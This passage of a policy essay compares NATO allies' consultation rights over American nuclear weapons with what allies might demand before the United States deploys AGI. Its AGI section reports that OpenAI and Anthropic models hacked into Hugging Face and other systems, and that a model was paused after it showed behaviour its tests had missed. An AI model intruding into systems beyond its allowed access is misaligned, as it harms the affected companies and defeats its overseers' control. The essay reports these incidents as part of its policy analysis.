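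**Italy** won a broader right of consent by rejecting a vague American assurance. In 1961 it already had a dual-key arrangement for the Jupiters and wanted a similar say over every nuclear weapon on its soil. The State Department offered a sentence saying that commanders would use the weapons under SACEUR's procedures and in line with NATO plans. This would have given Rome no say, and the Italians rejected it. By September the American embassy was reporting that Norstad was willing to accept a "consent for use" agreement, and it suggested that settling the outstanding issues early might make Italy more helpful about costs. On 13 January 1962 the two governments exchanged notes establishing a stockpile agreement and a separate "consent" agreement. The American Embassy, Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* sent the documents to Washington.

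West Germany asked mainly for consultation. In 1967 it wanted immediate notice whenever SACEUR requested weapons for use on or from German soil, and joint talks before the president released them. It reached an agreement with the Johnson administration, then asked President Nixon for further reassurance that it would have a chance to influence the decision to release weapons. Its 1971 agreement with Britain required the two countries' leaders to consult each other even if NATO as a whole had no opportunity to.

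Canada tried to keep its freedom to refuse but gave some of it up in advance. In 1951 the United States wanted to use Canadian bases and airspace for its nuclear bombers. Canadian officials would not give blanket permission because they feared that a nuclear strike in Asia could grow into a world war. The Americans suggested regular talks about dangerous situations, so that they would not have to make a formal request when they needed the bases and airspace. They wanted these talks to be "informal and exploratory" and to commit nobody. Canada was willing to promise that the Americans need not consult or even notify it if the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member, the cases most likely to lead to nuclear war.

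These differences troubled American officials, because one ally could use another's agreement as a precedent. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to treat all the allies alike. Holifield objected that Congress had required separate agreements so that it could judge each country on its merits. He was right that the allies differed, but a concession to Italy could still make it harder to refuse the next government that asked.

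### Why Britain declined a second key in 1983

This problem returned when Britain prepared to receive American cruise missiles under the 1979 decision. American crews would operate them, though Britain could have had a second key if it had bought the missiles. Ministers discussed the issue at 10 Downing Street on 8 March 1983. Some officials had considered insisting on a key, which would have turned a "joint decision" into "joint control".

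With a second key, a prime minister who opposed a launch could have ordered a British officer not to turn it. Without one, the American crew could have fired the missiles alone, so the prime minister would have had to rely on the president to keep a promise.

The British government turned the idea down for reasons that had little to do with the weapon itself:

- Asking for a key would have suggested that Britain had "lost confidence" in the United States.
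- Italy, which was also receiving cruise missiles, would have asked for one too.
- West Germany could not have followed, because its domestic politics ruled out even an indirect share in controlling a weapon that could hit the Soviet Union.

West Germany was due to receive cruise missiles too. If Britain and Italy had held keys, the West German government would have had to explain to a hostile public why it had none. Britain therefore gave up a stronger veto partly to spare two allies trouble at home. Britain also still had the promise of a joint decision, and the British and American governments signed an updated version in May 1983.

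### Missiles that had to leave their bases

The new missiles gave host governments another way to refuse their use. In a crisis, crews were supposed to drive the mobile launchers out to firing areas in the countryside so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them at their bases. British officials wanted the prime minister to approve any such move beforehand.

The Americans objected. They treated firing a weapon as a joint decision but let military commanders decide when to move it to safety. American bombers in Britain could already disperse or take off without the president and prime minister speaking first. NATO's alert procedures required consultation with the British government before the missiles dispersed, but SACEUR could disperse them on his own authority if a nuclear attack seemed imminent, and Britain accepted this exception. The agreement of May 1983 left off-base moves to "agreed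 NATO procedures".

Britain still had some practical power. Crews could fire the missiles from inside the bases but preferred the outside firing areas, and they needed help from the national authorities to move there. NATO parliamentarians therefore credited host governments with "an effective potential veto" in their 1985 report on nuclear weapons in the alliance.

This veto would have been strongest in a slow crisis, when a government had days to deny its cooperation and the Americans wanted to avoid a public quarrel. It would have been weakest after a sudden warning, when SACEUR could disperse the launchers by himself or fire from the bases. Using it would also have been an extraordinary step, since a government would have been obstructing its protector's troops just as war seemed imminent. The threat to withhold help was probably more useful to the hosts than withholding it, because American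 planners had to consider the threat in advance.

### Weapons outside the host's territory

No host could use its keys or roads to stop a weapon based elsewhere. If Britain had kept the cruise missiles in their bases in 1984, the president could still have used Pershing II missiles in West Germany, bombers in the United States or submarines in the Atlantic. Betts's point that sharing left the main American force outside allied control applies even to the allies with the best agreements.

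Norway's case shows that a country with nothing to withhold could demand little. It hosted no American nuclear weapons, so its request in 1960 concerned weapons that might land on its territory from elsewhere, and Norstad would not promise to wait for its approval. Italy obtained its consent agreement nearly two years later because it was supplying bases and storage sites that Washington wanted, and Norstad could give it control over those sites without limiting what he did with weapons in other countries.

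West Germany had the same difficulty with France. In 1974 France deployed Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile that it would probably have fired at Soviet troops on West German soil. The missiles were in France, so Bonn had no key to withhold and no bases to close. It spent more than a decade asking Paris for a consultation agreement like those it had with Washington and London. President François Mitterrand promised in February 1986 to consult Bonn, but the two governments had not worked out how to do so by the time the Cold War ended.

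Host countries had more leverage over short-range weapons. To hit a few tanks near the border, NATO could not easily have used a submarine's missile in place of nuclear artillery shells in West Germany. West German cooperation would therefore have mattered a good deal to such a strike, even though Bonn had no formal veto over it. For a strike on the Soviet Union, Washington had many other weapons.

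An ally hosting an American AI data centre could cut off its electricity, much as a host in the 1980s could have kept cruise missiles off its roads. But this veto would matter only if Washington could not run the same model elsewhere.

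## Does allied voice survive doubts about American reliability? Nuclear sharing since 2022

Host governments could use their keys and roads to stop a nuclear strike they did not want. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, however, NATO's non-nuclear members have worried mainly that Russia might threaten or attack them and an American president might decide not to respond. A veto cannot make a president respond, but an ally with a seat in the NPG can still hope that regular consultation will make him more willing to act, or at least give early warning that he will not.

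### The arrangement in late 2026

NATO publishes the NPG's membership, now 31 of the 32 allies. It also acknowledges that the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe and that some allies supply aircraft to deliver them.

NATO does not publish the number of bombs or where they are, so the usual figures are estimates. Bunde, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, the report of a panel of scholars called the European Nuclear Study Group, use figures for 2025 from the Federation of American Scientists:

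| Host | Estimated American bombs | Aircraft for the nuclear mission |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30–45 | Italian Tornados, which F-35s will replace, and American F-16s |
| Turkey | 20–30 | None listed |
| Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, which F-35s will replace |
| Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, which F-35s will replace |
| Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35s |

These ranges total 80 to 120 bombs, roughly half of the 200 or so short-range nuclear bombs in the American arsenal. The list leaves out Britain, where the Federation thinks American bombs may have returned.

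### What changed after the invasion

The bombs and aircraft are newer than in 2022, though the war explains only part of this. The United States had long planned to replace its older B61 bombs with the B61-12, which has a steerable tail. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that builds the warheads, said the new bombs were fully deployed in forward positions. The Netherlands and Belgium had also chosen the F-35 before the invasion. Germany had put off replacing its Tornados, but within weeks of the invasion it decided to buy 35 F-35s.

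Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, and both took seats in the NPG without hosting any bombs. On 21 October 2026 the NPG's High Level Group met in Helsinki to discuss modernising NATO's nuclear forces and strengthening its planning, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting* (2026).

Poland had belonged to the NPG for more than two decades when President Andrzej Duda said in October 2022 that he had discussed joining nuclear sharing with American leaders. He evidently did not think that a seat in the group could replace having the weapons nearby, and in March 2025 he publicly asked President Trump to move American bombs to Poland. Vice President JD Vance answered that he would be "shocked" if Trump supported moving nuclear weapons further east. In 1997 NATO had told Russia that it had no intention or plan to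 put nuclear weapons in new member countries. Bunde and colleagues consider that agreement effectively dead, but Poland was still not on their list of hosts in February 2026.

In June 2025 Britain announced that it would rejoin NATO's nuclear air mission by buying 12 F-35As, which can carry the B61-12, for about £1 billion. It retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and has since relied entirely on submarines. British pilots would carry American bombs, so for this mission Britain would be in the same position as Belgium, despite having nuclear weapons of its own. The plan is cheaper than developing a British air-launched warhead, which the study group considers far harder, but the group warns that the plan could collapse.

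These changes all gave more allies a part in NATO's nuclear mission, but none gave an ally a larger say in whether the United States uses a bomb.

### Doubts about Washington

In March 2025 Trump said of allies who spent too little on defence, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them." A month earlier Pete Hegseth, his defence secretary, had told European governments that the United States could no longer be "primarily focused" on Europe's security. In a survey by the Peace Research Center Prague, the share of Poles who considered America's commitment to NATO reliable fell from 73% in January 2025 to 51% in March.

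Doubts eased that summer, when American officials said nuclear protection was not in question. They returned in November, when the administration's new National Security Strategy harshly criticised European governments and spoke of cultivating resistance to Europe's course within European countries. In January 2026 Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. He later ruled out using force, but Denmark's seat in the NPG had not prevented a territorial demand from the country whose weapons protect it.

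Bunde and colleagues worry more about a smaller test of American commitment than about a full-scale nuclear war, in which they do not expect the United States to stand aside. In one of their scenarios, Russia waits until a crisis in Asia absorbs Washington's attention, makes demands of a NATO member and sets off a nuclear device at sea to show that it is serious. A president could respond slowly or ambiguously without formally abandoning an ally.

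They also fear that an American administration could use such a crisis to demand concessions on defence spending, regulation or support for its political agenda. An ally that urgently needed protection would have much less to bargain with than West Germany had in the 1960s, when Washington wanted its signature on the non-proliferation treaty.

Even so, most allied governments prefer American protection. *What Allies Want* (2025) describes workshops that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held with American and European experts in the winter of 2024–25. Participants broadly agreed that European governments would seek their own nuclear weapons only if they felt they had no choice. Europeans also feared that preparing too visibly for an American departure might convince Washington that it could leave.

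### The options on the table

The European Nuclear Study Group compared five options by how credible Russia would find each one and whether governments could pay for it, justify it legally and win public support for it. The options differ most in who would decide to use nuclear weapons.

| Option | Who would decide on nuclear use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on the United States | The American president | Washington could withdraw protection or charge a political price for it |
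| A larger French and British role | The French president and the British prime minister, separately | Both arsenals are small, and neither country has plans for limited nuclear use |
| A shared European deterrent | A group of governments or one European official | Governments could deadlock, and France refuses to hand over the decision |
| New national arsenals | Each new nuclear government | Treaty breaches, high costs and years of vulnerability to attack |
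| Conventional forces only | No one on behalf of Europe as a whole | Russia could threaten limited nuclear use without fearing a nuclear reply |

The group does not recommend any of the options, but it judges American protection the most credible and feasible for now. Its members think a larger French and British role would require few new nuclear weapons if it added to American protection, but much larger arsenals, probably including weapons for limited strikes, if it replaced that protection. France and Britain together have about 500 operational warheads, built to protect their own countries.

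A shared European deterrent would revive the disputes over the Multilateral Force. Bunde and colleagues expect that requiring unanimity would cause paralysis, and they doubt that majority voting would be fast enough. A single European official could decide quickly, but they think governments that struggle to agree on joint taxes would be unlikely to let one person start a nuclear war on their behalf.

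National arsenals would give each owner the most control. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland must pursue the most advanced capabilities, including nuclear ones. In a December 2024 poll, 49% of Poles thought their country should work on its own nuclear weapons and 35% disagreed. But Poland has no enrichment plants to make the material for a bomb, and Russia could attack the programme before it produced one. Germany has more expertise, but two treaties forbid it to have nuclear weapons. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in July 2025 that he saw "no chance at all" of changing them.

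The group still thinks governments might sensibly keep the technical ability to build a bomb, partly as diplomatic leverage. South Korea used roughly that kind of leverage in 2023.

### What France has offered

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy he called "forward deterrence", in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. He also ordered an increase in France's arsenal, which had been about 290 warheads, and said France would stop publishing the number. The transcript, Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, sets out what partners can do:

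- take part in French nuclear exercises
- support French nuclear operations with their own conventional forces
- host French nuclear signalling activities, such as flights
- temporarily host parts of France's strategic air force, when circumstances require it

Partners also get a political forum with France to discuss threats, intelligence and how a war might escalate, especially before it becomes nuclear. France and Germany announced a high-level nuclear steering group on the day of the speech.

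Macron explicitly ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution with partners. France alone will decide what counts as a vital interest, although it will take its allies' interests into account. It will not give a guarantee in the strict sense, because Macron thinks a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable to its enemies. American officials defended vague consultation rules in the 1960s on similar grounds.

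*La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure the French Ministry of the Armed Forces published in June 2026, adds that France's vital interests extend beyond the countries taking part in the scheme, because Europe should not have two tiers of protection. Sweden, which has joined, therefore has no stronger formal promise than Finland, which was not on the ministry's list of partners. Sweden does get practical ties with the French air force and regular access to French officials.

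France has moved quickly on the exercises. French Rafales and German Eurofighters flew the first joint drill in July 2026 (Satam, 2026, *French Rafales and German Eurofighters Conduct First Joint ‘Forward Deterrence’ Drill*). Germany also briefly hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale at its Nörvenich air base, according to Höller (2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

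In October British Typhoons escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. One analyst called this "a revolution" for a French force that had operated in complete autonomy since the 1960s (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*). By late October France's nuclear deterrence initiative had ten European partners, according to EconoTimes (2026, *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners*). A first French-Swedish exercise took place in November, without real nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

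On the five-level scale, partners can expect to be informed and heard. That is below the level West Germany reached with the 1969 guidelines, because France has ruled out shared nuclear planning. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes the result as a functional interdependence that leaves French command fully independent. This is accurate for conventional defence, where France wants allied radars, air defences and long-range missiles, but in nuclear matters almost all the dependence is on France.

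France may also prove unreliable. It elects a new president in 2027, and Marine Le Pen, the far-right leader, told parliament in March 2025 that "to share the [nuclear] deterrent is to abolish it." Macron was not offering to share it in her sense, but a successor who agreed with her could cancel the exercises and forums as easily as he created them.

### What Britain has offered

Britain gives its allies more say over nuclear policy than France does. It assigns its submarines to NATO's defence and, unlike France, belongs to the NPG.

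The decision to fire Britain's nuclear weapons still belongs to the prime minister, who "does not have to ask anyone's permission", according to an expert from a British defence institute quoted in RUSI's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026). The expert acknowledged very close technical links with the United States. Britain's Trident missiles are American, and Bunde and colleagues see no sustainable future for the British force without American cooperation. An ally that turned to Britain because it distrusted the United States would still depend on the United States indirectly.

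In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, which Bunde and colleagues quote, Britain and France said they would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe. The declaration leaves open whether that response would be nuclear. It says the two countries have independent forces but can coordinate them, and it created a joint steering group, which first met on 10 December 2025. Neither government can veto the other's use of nuclear weapons, and neither has offered any other ally a share in its decision.

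### South Korea's two-country version

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which gave South Korea a formal consultative body of its own, the Nuclear Consultative Group.

The declaration commits the United States to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. It also commits the two countries to plan together how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation, and promises more visits by American submarines and other strategic forces. In return, Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would keep its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an exchange similar to the one West Germany made in the 1960s.

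The group differs from NATO's arrangements in three ways. The United States keeps no nuclear bombs in South Korea, and South Korean pilots do not train to drop them, so Seoul has no role in delivery that it could refuse to carry out. Only two governments take part, which lets South Korea discuss its own defence in detail but leaves it without other allies to back its objections. The promise is also geographically narrow. The declaration would not oblige a president considering a nuclear strike in a war over Taiwan to consult Seoul, even though North Korea or China might retaliate against American bases in South Korea.

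"Every effort" resembles NATO's old condition, "time and circumstances permitting", because in both cases the president judges whether he has met it. In July 2024 the United States and South Korea adopted joint guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations, which suggests that South Korea has begun to shape rules in advance. But the guidelines are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much Seoul influenced them.

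The group has outlasted the presidents who created it. It met four times between July 2023 and January 2025, and again in December 2025 under Trump and South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung. South Korea removed Yoon from office and elected Lee during the eleven-month gap, so the gap may not mean that Washington had lost interest.

### Can consultation hold a reluctant protector?

The argument that institutions restrain a president is that he would have to dismantle so much to end nuclear sharing. European air forces have bought aircraft partly to carry the American bombs, and officials from both sides of the Atlantic work through the same planning cycle every year. Bunde and colleagues argue that ending these arrangements would do great political and military damage and be very expensive, so they continue by default.

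Events since 2025 fit this argument fairly well. Trump has criticised NATO more harshly than any previous president, yet in June 2026 his administration joined the NPG's first ministerial statement in 19 years. American bombs remained in Europe, and the High Level Group met in Helsinki that October.

The opposing argument is that these meetings continued because the administration wanted them to. Its officials pressed Europeans to take over conventional defence while repeatedly saying that nuclear protection would stay. Analysts close to the administration have argued that the United States must offer its allies credible nuclear protection to keep leverage over them. An administration that thought this way would keep attending the NPG whether or not the group could restrain it. Some officials did want to cut American troops in Europe, and there the firmest obstacle was an act of Congress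 that set a minimum of 76,000.

No one can tell these explanations apart unless a president tries to leave, and none has since 2022. The closest thing to a nuclear crisis came in October 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Biden strongly supported the alliance, so that episode cannot show how consultation would work under a president who did not support it.

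The way allies learned about American intentions counts against the institutional view. CSIS found that allies might judge American commitments by officials' public statements until the administration published its strategy documents. Some of their anxiety came from Vance's speech in Munich and a leaked group chat in which American officials accused Europeans of free riding. Although the NPG had existed for almost sixty years to keep allies informed, it had not given them enough confidence to discount the speech and the chat.

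The institutions probably make a slow withdrawal harder, since an administration would have to announce it, explain it to host governments and overcome opposition in Congress, which would give allies time to react. They help far less in the hours after a Russian nuclear threat, when a reluctant president could listen to every ally in the NPG and still do nothing.

European governments are acting as though they accept this. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands host American bombs and sit in the NPG, but they have also joined the French scheme, which gives them less say over nuclear policy than they have in NATO. Its main attraction is that France might act if the United States did not.

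## How far is deploying AGI like using nuclear weapons?

NATO designed its consultation rules for one kind of decision, whether to approve a commander's request to use nuclear weapons. If Washington promised to consult allies about AGI, it would first have to settle which decisions the promise covered, because building and deploying a model involves many.

The comparison does hold for the conditions that made NATO's allies want a voice. Americans have the technology, a bad decision could harm other countries within hours, and the governments at risk know little about the technology. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs his officials to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack computer systems, but it does not mention allied governments.

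### A weapon held back and a system in constant use

A nuclear strike happens at a particular moment, and NATO planned for one in order to avoid it, whereas a model is useful only while people are using it. In March 2026 a defence official told The Washington Times (2026) that Anthropic's models were helping to plan and support American operations in Iran. An ally who wanted a say in that would have had no single request to comment on, because officers could have put hundreds of questions to the model in a day, some about fuel and some about targets, too many for any committee to discuss.

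Washington therefore cannot consult allies before each use of most AI. Allies can still try to shape the rules in advance, which is where they had the most success in NATO. Constant use would also let them see whether the rules were being followed, an advantage over the 1969 guidelines, which no war ever tested. If Washington promised that a person would approve every target a model suggested, allies who could read the records would know within months whether officers kept the promise.

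Delay does more harm with AI, however. If NATO's governments had argued for a week about a nuclear strike, no bomb would have fallen that week, and most of them would have welcomed that. A week's argument about releasing a model costs a company revenue and keeps a useful tool from its customers. American officials, who would also worry about China catching up, would therefore tolerate allied delay less.

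The best argument against fixed consultation procedures in the 1960s, that they would weaken deterrence, applies much less to AGI. A company's plan to sell a new model to office workers does not deter adversaries, so Washington could accept a detailed timetable for consulting allies on public releases without weakening its defences. The argument still applies to cyberattacks, which depend on surprise.

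### One president, several companies

NATO allies knew whom they had to persuade, because only the president could release American nuclear weapons. But companies own the frontier AI models, and their executives make most of the decisions about them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a powerful model, company leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

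The US government can put heavy pressure on a company, but the limits of its power are unclear. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lawfare recounts that Defence Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

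In August a judge blocked the "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic. A week later a Pentagon official insisted that it still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic was also fighting a second label under a different law, so the official may have had a legal basis for saying so. In June the administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for about three weeks, but Trump's order that month expressly avoided creating a power to license models.

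A president's promise to consult allies would therefore cover less than it did in 1962. It could cover the government's own use of an AI model and perhaps its use of export controls, but a company could release a new model without breaking the promise. This makes the NPG, a committee of defence ministers, a poor template for consultation on decisions that companies make themselves.

Private development of AI also gives allies more people to bargain with. No NATO government could have negotiated with the laboratories that designed American warheads. But American AI companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI and work with a British government body on safety, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. If Washington took over the leading AI projects, decisions about deploying AGI would look much more like nuclear ones. Allies would then know whom to persuade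 but would lose their direct dealings with the companies.

### What allies can see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has visible infrastructure, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Checking what another country was doing with AI would mean looking into its military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about arms control between rivals, but an ally has the same difficulty. It can find a large American data centre on a satellite photograph without knowing what is running inside.

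The public models are also a poor guide to the strongest ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to keep training them at all. The Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, used an unreleased version of Claude.

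Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. OpenAI does not always know in advance how its models will behave. Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* how, in July, the company restored limited staff access to a model it had paused after internal use revealed behaviour its earlier tests had missed.

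An ally consulted only about public release would therefore have a say only after much of the danger had begun. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses behind closed doors. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Secrecy thus makes consultation more necessary but harder to get, because allies would depend entirely on what Americans chose to tell them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Some were of unreleased models, and developers sometimes removed safeguards so that the centre could test for dangers. Washington could brief allied ministers on these results, as it briefed the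 NPG on targeting.

However, the government itself has an incomplete view of companies' models. Under the June order, companies may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to others. If a company never planned to release a model, the 30-day period would never begin.

### Copies and upgrades

American squadrons can guard the bombs in Europe and take them home, but the United States could not take back a copy of a model's weights. American officials would therefore be more reluctant to share weights than they were to station warheads, and they would have to worry about spies stealing the ally's copy. These risks are a serious obstacle to joint ownership but a much smaller one to consultation, because officials can discuss what a model can do without handing it over.

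Copying also makes publishing a model's weights almost impossible to reverse, so allies have an especially strong claim to be heard before a company does it. Yet Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the review framework the White House developed under the June order covers only closed-source models, which leaves out these releases.

NATO could leave its 1969 guidelines provisional for seventeen years partly because nuclear artillery shells did much the same thing in 1986 as in 1969. AI rules go out of date much faster. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and by August 2026 it considered the framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

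That same summer OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it announced that the model had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

If ministers negotiated rules for a particular model, its successor would probably arrive before they finished. Regular meetings and rules tied to what a model can do would serve them better than a detailed text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a round table in the US Capitol where participants wanted governments to look for abilities such as automating research or working alone for long periods. Speakers expected such abilities to emerge piecemeal.

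There may therefore be no day when a president could tell the allies that AGI had arrived. A promise to consult "before deploying AGI" would let Washington keep saying that it had not, much as the phrase "circumstances permitting" let Cold War presidents skip consultation. A promise tied to specific abilities would be firmer, but someone would have to measure them. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of cyber ability. Because the tests are classified, allies could have a right to be consulted about covered models and never learn that a model had qualified.

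### Allies who are also competitors

The Soviet Union threatened both West Germany and the United States. NATO members quarrelled over trade, but West Germany had no warhead industry, so an American briefing on nuclear targets had no commercial value to a German company. By contrast, advance notice of an unreleased AI model's capabilities and release date could be very valuable to the French company Mistral. American companies would have good commercial reasons to oppose giving allies such briefings. The June order already provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when companies show models to their own government, and they would surely want more protection if foreign officials were briefed.

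Commercial rivalry makes allied influence harder to get, but also gives allies more reason to want it. A president who let Soviet troops take Hamburg would have lost American soldiers and much of America's influence in Europe, but a president might benefit, at least for a while, from AI deployments that moved profits and jobs from Europe to the United States. Trump's order lists "our global AI dominance" among its aims. Participants at the Federation's round table warned that countries that adopt advanced AI early may gain growing advantages in research and decision-making, so some allies could lose ground permanently.

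Consultation works best when the protector wants roughly what its allies want and mainly needs to hear how a plan would affect them. When one side's loss is the other's gain, the protector may hear an objection and go ahead anyway. Rivalry therefore supports the third view, that allies need ownership or a capability of their own, at least on economic questions. American and allied interests overlap much more on accidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and an allied warning about these would be useful to Washington too.

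### What allies can withhold

NATO's host countries supplied territory and aircraft that Washington could not quickly replace, so a host could have stopped a particular use of nuclear weapons on a given day by withholding them.

Allies can offer different things for AI. MacAskill's list of possible threats, written for Forethought, also includes barring allied citizens from American projects and even attacking data centres, though no government could threaten such an attack and remain an ally. The more realistic threats vary widely in strength.

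ASML's chipmaking machines are the hardest thing for the United States to replace, but a Dutch refusal to sell them would reduce the supply of new chips only over years. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. MacAskill adds that allies could threaten to supply China instead, but few would believe this threat from a government that also fears China.

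Data centres and energy look most like NATO bases, since both put American equipment on allied soil, but they probably give allies less leverage. Electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other countries MacAskill would include as founders, and the supply would be easier to expand there. A company could also copy its model to a data centre elsewhere, but the US Air Force could not relocate a runway that way. Allied sites would matter more if American companies ran badly short of power.

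Allies get less leverage than it might seem from their citizens who work at American AI labs. A democratic government could hardly stop its citizens from working in California, and many of them could apply to become Americans. The June export controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so Washington was prepared to do without foreign staff on some models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone (Kahn 2026), perhaps because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. Foreign researchers will also become easier to replace as models do more of the research.

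European governments have already used market access to influence American AI companies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with the EU's code of practice, among other legal requirements. European governments had no seat on any American committee, but they could write rules for a market where American companies want to sell. This leverage works on companies, but hardly at all on a president who wants a cyber weapon. It would also weaken if companies kept their best models internal. They would still need customers under one idea Mills reports, which is to sell products for business and science while keeping the strongest models inside the company.

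None of these would let an ally stop a particular deployment, as a Belgian government could keep its pilots out of a nuclear strike by grounding them. Allies can use chips and markets only to bargain over rules and access, months or years in advance. Some also have more leverage than others. The Netherlands has ASML and the EU has a huge market, while Norway or Portugal would have to bargain as part of a group. MacAskill doesn't estimate how long the United States could manage without any of these contributions, so the value of a threat to withhold them is mostly guesswork.

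Allies still have the old kind of leverage in war, because an American operation planned with AI may need their airfields, ports or airspace, and they can refuse.

### Which decisions suit consultation?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. Allies also have a stake in military use and in how countries share the economic gains. The ratings below combine how long a decision usually takes, whether allies can see it coming and whether their objections could change it.

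| Decision | Who decides now | Usual time | Fit with consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | The company | Months | Fair |
| Internal use for AI research | The company | Continuous | Poor |
| Military or cyber use | The US government, sometimes within limits set by a company's contract | Hours for an operation, months for a policy | Good for policy, poor for operations |
| Public release | The company, often after a voluntary government review | Weeks | Good |
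| Sharing the gains | Companies and governments, with no settled process | Years | Good, but being heard is not enough |

Companies can delay training when they want to. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and at first gave no date for restarting it. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a company could not commit that much money quickly. Allies would have plenty of time to comment, but no company is currently obliged to tell them what it plans to train.

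Internal use for AI research may be the decision that matters most to allies. If models help to build their successors, a company could move far ahead of every other country without selling anything. Yet it is the hardest to consult on, because it looks like ordinary work. Researchers do not announce each time they ask a model to improve some training code, and the effects build up over thousands of such requests. Allies could reasonably ask to be told when a company first lets a model run research by itself and to receive reports of serious incidents, but they could not expect to discuss each experiment.

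Military use of AGI needs a division like NATO's between planning the use of nuclear weapons and authorizing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Thousands of people may soon use these models daily, and allies can influence only the general rules for their use.

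Cyber operations raise a further problem. If an American model finds a flaw in widely used software, officials can have the flaw fixed or keep it secret to use in an attack. Keeping it secret leaves hospitals and power grids in allied countries exposed to anyone else who finds it. Allies have a strong claim to be heard on the policy for making that choice, even if Washington never tells them about a particular attack.

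Public release is the kind of deployment best suited to allied consultation, because the company sets a date, the government already examines many models beforehand, and allies would have a specific release to object to. Allies do not yet take part in these reviews. In August they were still waiting to see the White House's review framework, and officials would not say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Washington could consult allies without creating a new procedure by giving their experts some of the test results from the review it already runs.

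Sharing the gains allows the most time and needs the least military secrecy. Under MacAskill's plan, countries that gave up training frontier models would share a tenth of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Governments could negotiate such terms over years, as they do with trade agreements. But consultation alone would give a country no claim to the money, so allies would need a binding treaty.

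### Is there time to consult?

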